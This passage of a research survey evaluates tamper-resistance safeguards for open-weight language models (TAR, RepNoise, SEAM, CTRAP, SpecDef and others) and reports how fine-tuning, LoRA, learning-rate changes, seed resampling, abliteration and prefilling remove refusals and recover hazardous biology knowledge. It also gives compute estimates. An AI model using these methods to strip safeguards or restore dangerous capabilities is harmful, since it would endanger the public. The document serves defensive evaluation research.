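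TAR lowered the biosecurity model's accuracy in subjects unrelated to the removed knowledge from 67.3% to 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training on economics texts raised the model's economics score from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its biosecurity score stayed at 24%.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. A model trained with TAR to keep refusing harmful requests still complied with 63.9% of them after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. An older Llama model trained with RepNoise complied with 74.5% in the same test.

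Many of the 28 attacks were also similar. Twenty used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different settings. Two used low-rank adapters (LoRA), the low-compute fine-tuning method described in the first section, and both largely broke the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged this, but two failures barely affect an average over 28 attacks.

### Small changes to the attacks broke both defences

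Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the two teams' published weights. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each team claimed to resist, and began by rerunning the original attacks.

Fine-tuning programs normally shuffle the training examples into an order determined by a number called the random seed. The RepNoise team had switched shuffling off, so each of their attacks gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues switched it on and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks. Two had reportedly failed completely and one had reached about 45%, but the most successful of the five runs now exceeded 60% for each attack. The published figures lay within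 the range of the new results, so the original teams had not misreported anything, but each figure was a single draw from a wide distribution.

An attacker can keep the best run and delete the rest. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.3$, an attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs and needs between three and four runs on average, so a defence that stops 70% of attempts only about triples the work of an attack. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a master's-level study at MIT, found the same inconsistency in TAR. It was harder to break than an undefended model, but the same attack could succeed from some random starting points and fail from others.

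Attacks did even more damage when Qi and colleagues replaced each team's own fine-tuning program with a widely used standard one. The RepNoise program had computed the attacker's loss on the questions, the answers and the padding that fills out short examples. When they used the standard program and computed the loss only on the answers, the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more consistent.

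The most informative change was to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the attacker's steps throughout training. Qi and colleagues saw the attacker's loss on TAR jump in the first few steps, where the gradients were enormous. They suspected that these gradients caused oversized updates that wrecked the model before it could relearn anything, so they started the attack with smaller steps. The jump largely disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the biosecurity knowledge in every run.

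Qi and colleagues estimate that the whole attack takes about $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, the same as before the change. An H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak, so at 40% of that speed one chip would take about 37 minutes.

### The knowledge was still there

RepNoise and TAR both aimed to remove harmful knowledge. Qi and colleagues tested whether they had by fine-tuning the defended models on harmless data, which cannot bring back knowledge that is gone. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's biosecurity score largely recovered after fine-tuning on text from the retain set, the material that the defence was supposed to leave alone.

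Bypassing the defence in the first published TAR model did not require fine-tuning. The model scored no better than guessing when the questions were in the benchmark's usual format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format, and had people or GPT-4o identify the answer in the full reply, it scored above 45%.

Tamirisa and colleagues released a second model without this weakness, but it gave garbled replies to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored 4.8% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and 21.1% on a programming test, down from 54.7%. It also complied with 32% of the requests in a general set of harmful prompts, up from 22%. The model therefore fails the stability condition for immunization described in the first section, as well as the resistance condition.

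Even so, Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress. TAR did make attacks less likely to work in some settings, and they think such defences may make attacks harder in some cases. A defence that fails against a determined attacker could also stop honest users from removing a safeguard by accident. They mainly advise claiming less, and give the ratings for safes as an example. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

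Comparable ratings for open-weight models would need agreed tests. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed dozens of defences but evaluated them using different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a shared set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 models.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They also called tamper-resistance "a tractable problem". When Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) published *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* at ICLR, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and wrote instead that progress on tamper-resistance is possible.

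They had found two faults in their earlier work. The retain set had contained much of the hazardous material, so the training preserved some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. This was why the first model answered correctly in the chat format. The second fault was that a software library had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default, so the tests shuffled the examples only into orders already used in training.

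After the shuffling was corrected, TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. At 500 steps it was consistent for nearly all the attacks, so the researchers shortened the tests to 500 steps and averaged three runs of each.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Length of attacks | 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Biosecurity score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
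| Chemical security score after attack | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity score after attack | 29.5% | 28.6% |

Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results don't directly refute the new claim, but the new paper's own figures limit it. Of the 26 biosecurity attacks, 18 left the score at 30% or lower, but six raised it above 50%. Four of those six changed the learning rate or its schedule. The other two used LoRA, which an attacker on a small budget would probably try first, and reached 68% and 62%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%.

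Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR withstands an attack, the model loses its other abilities as well. This doesn't harm the defender if the person training the model is an attacker, but an honest user whose data included some of the hazardous material would ruin the model by accident. They conclude that tamper-resistance increases the initial effort needed for misuse but "can eventually be circumvented".

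### Attacks that involve no training

All these attacks train the model. Kuo and colleagues instead used abliteration, which suppresses a model's refusals, and prefilling, which sidesteps them. Of the defences tested, these two methods succeeded most often against SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model (the first section gives the success rates).

TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM did. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with TAR, abliteration raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 5% to 26% on one set of prompts and from 4% to 62% on another. Without a defence, compliance after the attack was 85% and 97%. On a third set, the TAR model already complied with 29% of requests before any attack.

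These results somewhat favour the attacker, because a request counted as a success if any one of 96 variants of abliteration worked on it. With a single variant, chosen in advance on other prompts, success against TAR was 6% on the first set and 30% on the second. An attacker can run all 96, but must then pick out the useful answers. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own TAR models, with inner loops of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, and tested refusals, where TAR had always been weaker. On the other hand, some of TAR's advantage may come from damage to the model, whose MMLU score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% without the defence.

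*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one with safety built into its original training. Attacks substantially increased harmful answers without altering the weights, by changing the prompt, the start of the reply or the model's internal activity. The paper recommends that developers test for attacks at all these levels, as well as on the weights, before releasing a model.

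Kuo and colleagues responded with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's two loops to abliteration. In the inner loop, the developer computes a refusal direction for each layer and makes the edit that helps an attacker most. The outer loop then updates the weights so that the edited model is worse at producing harmful answers. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

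In a separate experiment on the larger Llama model, ART alone helped only against abliteration. It cut that attack's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning attacks succeeded about 77% of the time, as often as before. Adding ART to TAR gave the best combined result, though success rates were still high, at 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues think closing the gap will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

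### How similar the attack has to be

TAR's protection depends on the attacker using a method close, but not necessarily identical, to one that the developer simulated. Training with inner loops of 64 steps made the model resistant to many attacks of 500 steps. In the revised tests, TAR also held when the attacker used hazardous text not used in its training, or changed the number of examples per step. But it failed against LoRA, which pursues the same goal by a slightly different method. A developer cannot tell from the training objective which differences will matter.

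RepNoise does not simulate attacks, but it has a similar limit because its designers used a narrow range of fine-tuning attacks to choose its settings and judge its success. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that defences applied before release may share such limits when the attacker adapts.

Tamirisa and colleagues think patching can improve the defence. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous training text, so they added a short attack of this kind to the inner loop. The biosecurity score after such attacks dropped from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is good evidence that developers can fix a weakness once they know about it, but they have to find it before they release the model.

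## Six defences when the attacker trains for longer

An attacker doesn't always need a new method, and can instead run the attack that the developer tested past the point where the developer stopped. Zloczower and colleagues tried this on six defences. They also surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and argue that all fifteen share a weakness, because the developer designs the protection by assuming limits on the attack that nothing enforces after release.

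### Anchoring and self-destruction

Zloczower and colleagues sort the defences by whether they try to deny the attacker a harmful model or a capable one. Twelve of the fifteen, including TAR and RepNoise, use what they call anchoring, which tries to stop the model from learning harmful answers. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, rely on self-destruction. They let the attacker train the model on harmful answers but try to make that training wreck its general abilities. The 2022 method of Henderson and colleagues counts as anchoring, despite the title *Self-Destructing Models*, because it makes one task hard to learn without damaging the model's other abilities.

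### What each defence assumes about the attack

Zloczower and colleagues reduce the fifteen training objectives to four templates. Each includes an alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$. The safety loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when it does ordinary tasks well. The attacker tries to lower the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$.

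One template prepares the model for disturbances of limited size:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_c(\theta).$$

The developer looks for weights $\theta$ that stay safe and useful under the worst disturbance $\delta$ in a permitted set $\Delta$. The disturbance can apply to the weights or, as in Vaccine, to the activations. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the activations a model computes for prompts it has learned to refuse, and that more harmful data shifts them further. They therefore disturb the activations on purpose during safety training. At each step they compute the gradient $\nabla$ of the alignment loss with respect to the activations, add

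$$\epsilon = \rho \, \frac{\nabla}{\lVert \nabla \rVert},$$

and update the weights so that the model still refuses. If the gradient were $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\rho$ were 2, the disturbance would be $(1.2, 1.6)$. Its length is always $\rho$.

An attacker's training faces no such limit. It shifts a layer's output by the change in the layer's weights multiplied by the layer's input, and this shift can keep growing with every step. Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. The company runs the training and decides when it ends, so assuming a bounded disturbance is more reasonable there than for a model anyone can download.

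Another template tries to remove harmful information:

$$\alpha \, R_{\text{purge}}(\mathcal{D}_h) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \beta \, \mathcal{L}_h.$$

Here $R_{\text{purge}}$, which is the noise term in RepNoise, penalises useful structure in the model's activations on the harmful text $\mathcal{D}_h$. The purge applies to the activations the model has at release, and further training can build new ones. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models treated with either RepNoise or another knowledge-removal method. Both methods slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the attacker's loss was close to its level on an undefended model.

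Yi and colleagues concluded that a model with its general abilities intact will always relearn, so they made those abilities the target. Their defence, CTRAP, uses a template that simulates an attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda \, R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h).$$

Here $\theta'$ is the model after the simulated attack, and $R$ penalises whatever the developer doesn't want to find there. TAR uses this template to keep the attacked model safe. In CTRAP the simulated attack is a single step of gradient descent, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$, and $R$ is the average of

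$$-\log p(\text{“error”} \mid \text{the conversation so far}; \theta')$$

over ordinary dialogue. This is about 0.69 if the attacked model gives the word "error" a probability of 0.5, and about 0.01 if it gives it 0.99. Training therefore looks for weights from which a harmful step leads towards a model that can only write "error". In one of the published examples, an attacked model begins a normal sentence and then repeats that word to the end of its answer.

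How well the defence works depends on the size of the simulated step, $\alpha$. After a small attack, 2.2% of the model's replies were harmful with $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 12.2% with 0.01 and 10.8% with 0.5. Yi and colleagues suggest that a step of the wrong size fails to imitate the real attack, but a developer cannot know what step size a real attacker will use.

The remaining template adds a term that ties harmful progress to general damage:

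$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\mathcal{D}_h, \mathcal{D}_c) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of ordinary tasks. SEAM, by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, does this most directly. Write $g_h$ and $g_c$ for the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss. SEAM's coupling term is the cosine of the angle between them, which training pushes below zero so that the two gradients point in opposing directions. If an attacker then takes a harmful step with learning rate $r$, the capability loss changes by about

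$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta - r g_h) - \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) \approx -r \, \lVert g_h \rVert \, \lVert g_c \rVert \cos(g_h, g_c).$$

If both gradients have length 2, the cosine between them is −0.5 and $r = 0.1$, the capability loss rises by 0.2. SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model's capabilities. The approximation holds only close to the released weights, because both gradients change as the weights move.

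*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, through its training data. It teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so a question about bullying might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. Harmful fine-tuning makes those answers less likely. Because the answers are well written, Chen and colleagues reason that the model's ability to write well should suffer too. Their theorem shows only that such damage occurs for some parameter settings in a simplified model. In practice, a model might stop answering harmful questions with biographies and still be able to write one when asked.

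### What longer training did

The self-destructing defences had looked good in their designers' own tests. Chen and colleagues attacked an SDD-defended Llama 2 chat model with up to 100 harmful examples. None of its answers received the highest harm rating, compared with 80% for the undefended model. Harmful fine-tuning also cut the defended model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 47% to 29%, as intended. Yi and colleagues attacked CTRAP with up to 500 examples. On Gemma 2, 11.3% of replies were harmful after 500 examples, compared with 65.5% without a special defence. The defended model's figure was still rising when the test ended, having been 2.5% with 300 examples and 7.2% with 400.

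Zloczower and colleagues had their attacker train each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or passes through the data, which took 3,375 steps in all. The attacker used LoRA at three learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The researchers tested four chat models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr) and protected each with one of six defences at a time: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP or SDD. They compared the resulting 72 attacks on defended models with the same attacks on undefended ones.

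They saved each model at 21 checkpoints during the attack and measured its harmfulness and capability. For harmfulness, an automatic judge gave each answer to 1,000 harmful prompts a score from 0 to 1, based on how useful it was to the person asking. For capability, they averaged the model's accuracy on samples from four standard multiple-choice tests.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The average rise was 0.372, but that count includes rises as small as 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so by then it made practically no difference which defence the developer had used, or whether there had been one.

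Breaking the defences usually didn't take much training either. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Each step of that epoch uses new examples, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of longer training from that of more data. An attacker can easily supply both, since the examples came from a public dataset.

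The results varied a good deal between models, as these four runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
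| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Attacking Vaccine left the attacker with a more capable model than the one they had downloaded. CTRAP's trap did some damage, but the attacked Zephyr model kept most of its capability score and became very harmful.

VAA, short for vulnerability-aware alignment, is the real exception. It uses a trial attack to find which refusals the model loses and which it keeps. It then trains the model while making small changes to the weights, emphasising whichever group of examples the model is handling worse. On Zephyr, harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But VAA reduced Zephyr's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. The protection also didn't carry over to Llama-3.1, where VAA was level with the other defences at the highest learning rate.

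On Qwen3, VAA behaved more like a self-destructing defence. Harmfulness rose and then fell back, while capability dropped to roughly the level of guessing. The final model would be of little use to an attacker. But an attacker can save copies during training and keep the best one, so the outcome depends on how capable the model still was when its harmfulness peaked.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, on one dataset and with one training objective. Results can differ widely between seeds, as the tests of TAR showed, so more runs could change the averages in either direction. The capability questions were also used to help choose the settings for four of the defences. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove biological knowledge, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to protect refusals, so its result is weak evidence about the original method. VAA on Zephyr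 might fail if the attack ran for more than three epochs.

None of the six defences came from the information-removal template, and SEAM was not among them. SEAM's designers did test it against attacks of up to 50,000 steps at very low learning rates. The defended Llama 2 model still produced no harmful answers, but its average score on general tests fell from about 51% to about 25%, so the longer training had ruined the model, as the designers intended. When the attacker also trained the model on ordinary tasks to protect its abilities, harmful answers rose to only 9.4%, compared with 65.7% for an undefended model.

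These results are strong but have some gaps. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if more than 10% of answers are harmful and the general score stays above 30%. Two of their attacks on Llama 3 models met that standard. One produced 17.5% harmful answers with a general score of 40.4%, although the undefended version gave 77.4% harmful answers. They also failed to restore a collapsed model with 50 epochs of further training, but an attacker can go back to the downloaded file and try a gentler attack. Abliteration, which edits the weights without training them, doesn't trigger the collapse. It succeeded on 98% of prompts, against 99% without SEAM. Further training on more varied refusals reduced this to 36%.

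### Searching for the worst attack

Attackers can change more than the length of training, and *TamperBench* searches for the most damaging changes. For each pairing of a model and one of nine attacks, an automatic search tries 40 settings. It keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search can select a broken model. For example, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when harmfulness was the only goal.

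Even with the limit, at least one attack raised each of the 21 models' harmfulness above 0.74, on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale that Zloczower and colleagues used. The most damaging attack was usually one that combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, though it averaged only slightly higher than harmful fine-tuning alone, at 0.84 against 0.82. Larger models were no safer in a smaller trial, where 64 harmful examples raised the harmfulness of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights to 0.93.

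The same search largely defeated seven defences on three models. Booster, SDD and two others ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average on the Llama model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. TAR's published weights did better, with a worst case 0.12 below the undefended model's, but they scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% without TAR. The benchmark may understate the protection here because it measures the permitted loss from the defended model's own starting score. An attack on TAR can therefore count as successful even if the resulting model answers few hard questions correctly.

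*TamperBench* also shows how much a defence's results depend on the attacker its developer assumes. In a separate trial, the attacker had at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful, and a search tuned the defence's settings to that attack. Booster then cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defence in the trial ended at 0.82 or higher, with either default or tuned settings. Booster's designers were justified in reporting success against a weak attack, but someone who downloads the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

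### One score for the whole attack

A worst-case score does not distinguish a model that gives way after 50 steps from one that lasts for 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, try to capture the difference by testing a model every 100 steps during an attack of 500. At step $t$ they measure safety $S(t)$, the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability $C(t)$, its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the average of the product over the run:

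$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T S(t) \, C(t) \, dt.$$

(The published formula omits the $1/T$, but the published scores are all below 1 and make sense only with it.) A model that gets 60% of the biology questions wrong and 50% of the general ones right throughout the attack would score 0.30. Because the two are multiplied at each step, a model can't get a high score by being safe early in the attack and capable later.

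Of eleven models, the small, undefended Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358, and the TAR model lowest, at 0.145. TAR's average capability was 0.144, and its average safety was 0.917, which means it got over 90% of the safety questions wrong. Guessing among four options would get only 75% wrong, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers at all. A Llama model with another defence, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, against 0.316 for a similar undefended model. With only 100 questions per test, that gap could easily be chance.

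The integral is more useful for exposing broken models than for ranking defences. An undefended model that knows little biology looks more resistant than it is. The score also falls when an attack destroys a model's abilities, which is what CTRAP, SEAM and SDD are designed to make happen. A fairer measure for those defences would record capability before the attack, when any loss hurts honest users, separately from capability during it.

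### OpenAI's attack on its own model

All these tests measure how well a defence holds. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would remove its safeguards, and measured how dangerous the resulting model could be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, good training software and the ability to collect specialist data, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training reinforces the ones that score well.

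Removing the refusals was easy. A further round of training that rewarded compliance brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero, and the model kept its score on a hard science test. The biology attack also included training on specialist questions and in using a web browser. The released model had scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the attacked version scored higher than human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

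They mainly compared the attacked gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The attacked gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the others. The two were about equal on tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. Other open models already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had also roughly halved the biology material in several of its training datasets, but there was no sign, in a comparison with a similar model, that this had weakened gpt-oss in biology.

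The attack achieved little in cybersecurity. Training on 264 hacking exercises raised the model's score on professional-level problems by less than the margin of error, and none of the models tested could break into the simulated networks without hints. The released model had never refused these exercises, so there was no hidden ability for the attack to unlock. Most of the model's failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

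According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the attacked model did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Such tests are a better basis for a release than a defence's measured resistance, because they don't require the safeguards to survive. However, they assume that OpenAI attacked the model about as well as anyone else could, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which their attacks may have fallen short. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not attack the other open models, so the comparison understates what those models could do.

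The argument for release also depended on gpt-oss being too weak to be very dangerous, whoever used it. The best open-weight models are now much stronger. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to the High level without any single release looking decisive. They expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. Developers would then probably need new protections. As one example, Wallace and colleagues suggested preventing users from training a model towards certain tasks, citing TAR.

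## SpecDef: provably slower fine-tuning, and the proof that it can be undone

The defences in the last two sections rest mainly on test results. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* (2026), Rosati and colleagues describe a defence with mathematical backing, called Spectral Deformation or SpecDef. It rewrites some of a model's weight matrices so that the model gives the same answers as before but is very hard to train. They derive bounds that link the rewriting to slower training, but they also prove that an attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it, and a broad class of similar defences, by making the model larger. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues had presented an early version in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (2025) as a lock on all further training.

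### Why high curvature forces small steps

Training converges when the weights settle where the loss is low, and the convergence rate is how quickly they get there. Convergence-rate control means preparing the released weights so that further training converges slowly. Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to do this. The first is to put the weights in a bad local minimum, a point that gradient descent can't leave even though the loss is lower elsewhere. But such points are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding random noise to the training. The second is to move the weights far from any harmful setting, but fine-tuning usually needs only a short move, and earlier attempts to lengthen it failed. The remaining option is to control the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

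The smoothness constant $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss in any direction. For example, a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(Lx^2 + y^2)$ has curvature $L$ along $x$ and 1 along $y$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta L$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$. If $\eta$ is above $2/L$, each step overshoots zero and leaves $x$ further from it than before, so training diverges. The ideal rate for $x$ is $1/L$, but at that rate $y$ shrinks by only one part in $L$ per step. The attacker needs 7 steps to halve $y$ when $L = 10$, and almost 14,000 when $L = 20{,}000$.

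For smooth losses in general, the paper gives a number of steps $k$ after which gradient descent is sure to have found a point where the gradient is no longer than $\epsilon$:

$$k \ge \frac{\big(L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the released weights and $\theta_*$ for the point the attacker is heading towards. Raising $L$ by a factor of 10,000 raises this number by a factor of 100 million. Nesterov's method adds momentum to gradient descent and has the best possible guarantee for methods that use only gradients. On a bowl-shaped loss, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after

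$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, so the same increase in $L$ costs it a factor of only 100.

Both formulas give a number of steps that is enough in the worst case. An attacker whose loss happens to have an easy shape may need far fewer. A large $L$ therefore removes the attacker's guarantee of finishing quickly, but it doesn't prove that the attack must be slow.

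The cap on the learning rate matters more in practice. Many language models stop learning when the rate falls below about 0.000001, because the updates become too small to have any effect. If the loss is so sharply curved that training diverges at every higher rate, the attacker has no usable rate left. This is the reverse of the plateau in the second section, where the slope was too gentle and the attacker could respond with larger steps.

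### From a weight matrix to the curvature

A developer can't set $L$ directly, because the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature, has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. Theorem 3 in the paper avoids this problem by relating the Hessian to individual weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. $L$ is always at least as large as the Hessian's $\sigma_1$.

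The smallest example is a network of three single numbers, $f = c\,b\,a\,x$. Differentiating with respect to $a$ and then $c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial c} = b\,x.$$

With $x = 1$ and $b = 20{,}000$, the Hessian contains an entry of 20,000, so its largest singular value is at least that. In a real network the three numbers are matrices, and the corresponding block of the Hessian is a product $ABC$ in which $B$ is a weight matrix. Theorem 3 states that

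$$\sigma_1(\text{Hessian}) \ge q\,\sigma_1(B), \qquad q = \max_{i,\,j}\; u_i\,\sigma_i(A) \cdot v_j\,\sigma_j(C).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value. $A$ and $C$ contain everything else in the block, such as the input and the slopes of the activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers). $u_i$ and $v_j$ are cosines that measure how closely the directions stretched by neighbouring matrices align. If those directions are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, so a developer may need to alter several matrices to be sure of an effect.

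Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on tiny three-layer networks. When they raised the middle matrix's $\sigma_1$ from 1 to 1,000, the Hessian's $\sigma_1$ rose from about 1.5 to 580 on average, and the bound from about 0.3 to 309. The proof starts with the curvature of the network's output. The result also applies to the loss while the model still does badly on the attacker's examples, but less reliably once the model fits them well, so the guarantee is weakest against an attacker who starts close to the goal.

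### The construction

Take a layer whose weight matrix is $W = \operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$, which doubles the first number it receives and leaves the second alone. SpecDef multiplies the larger singular value by a multiplier $\alpha$, here 10,000, and inserts a compensating layer after it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/10000 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 20000 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

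The input $(3, 5)$ becomes $(60{,}000,\ 5)$ and then $(6, 5)$, which is what $W$ alone would give. But the two versions respond very differently to training. If a training step adds 0.001 to the top-left entry, the first output changes from 6 to 6.003 in $W$, but from 6 to 66 in the compensating layer.

Real weight matrices are not diagonal, so SpecDef first applies the singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. It then multiplies the largest singular values, which are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, by $\alpha$, and the inserted layer reverses the change. In most of the language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues altered 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. Altering ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (about 20 billion parameters) took under 15 seconds. The developer needs no harmful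 data, so does not have to guess what the attacker will train on.

The model performs almost the same as before because its output is unchanged apart from rounding errors. With multipliers from 1,000 to a billion, scores on five standard tests changed by at most one point, whereas TAR lowered its model's MMLU score by over 12 points. SpecDef meets the stability condition from the first section better than any defence described so far, but it does not meet the trainability condition at all, because it blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning.

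### Earlier defences at five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues also compare earlier defences under one relearning attack, which is fine-tuning that restores knowledge a defence removed or suppressed. They took weights published by other teams, trained them on about 1,000 WMDP-bio questions and tested them on 255 others. They repeated this at five learning rates, with three random seeds each. A run ended when the model scored above 60%, after 510 steps, or when its perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and they treated a doubling as divergence.

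The table shows the average number of steps to reach 60% at three of the five rates. ELM and NPO are unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge.

| Model | Score before attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached | 66 | 46 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not reached | 40 | 33 |
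| TAR | 29% | not reached | 126 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20% | diverged | diverged | diverged |

At the lowest rate, seven of nine earlier defences kept the model below 60% for all 510 steps. At the highest, every one of the nine gave way within an average of 66 steps or fewer. A developer who had tested only the lowest rate could have honestly reported strong resistance. (A model trained on filtered data lasted longer, as the next section explains.)

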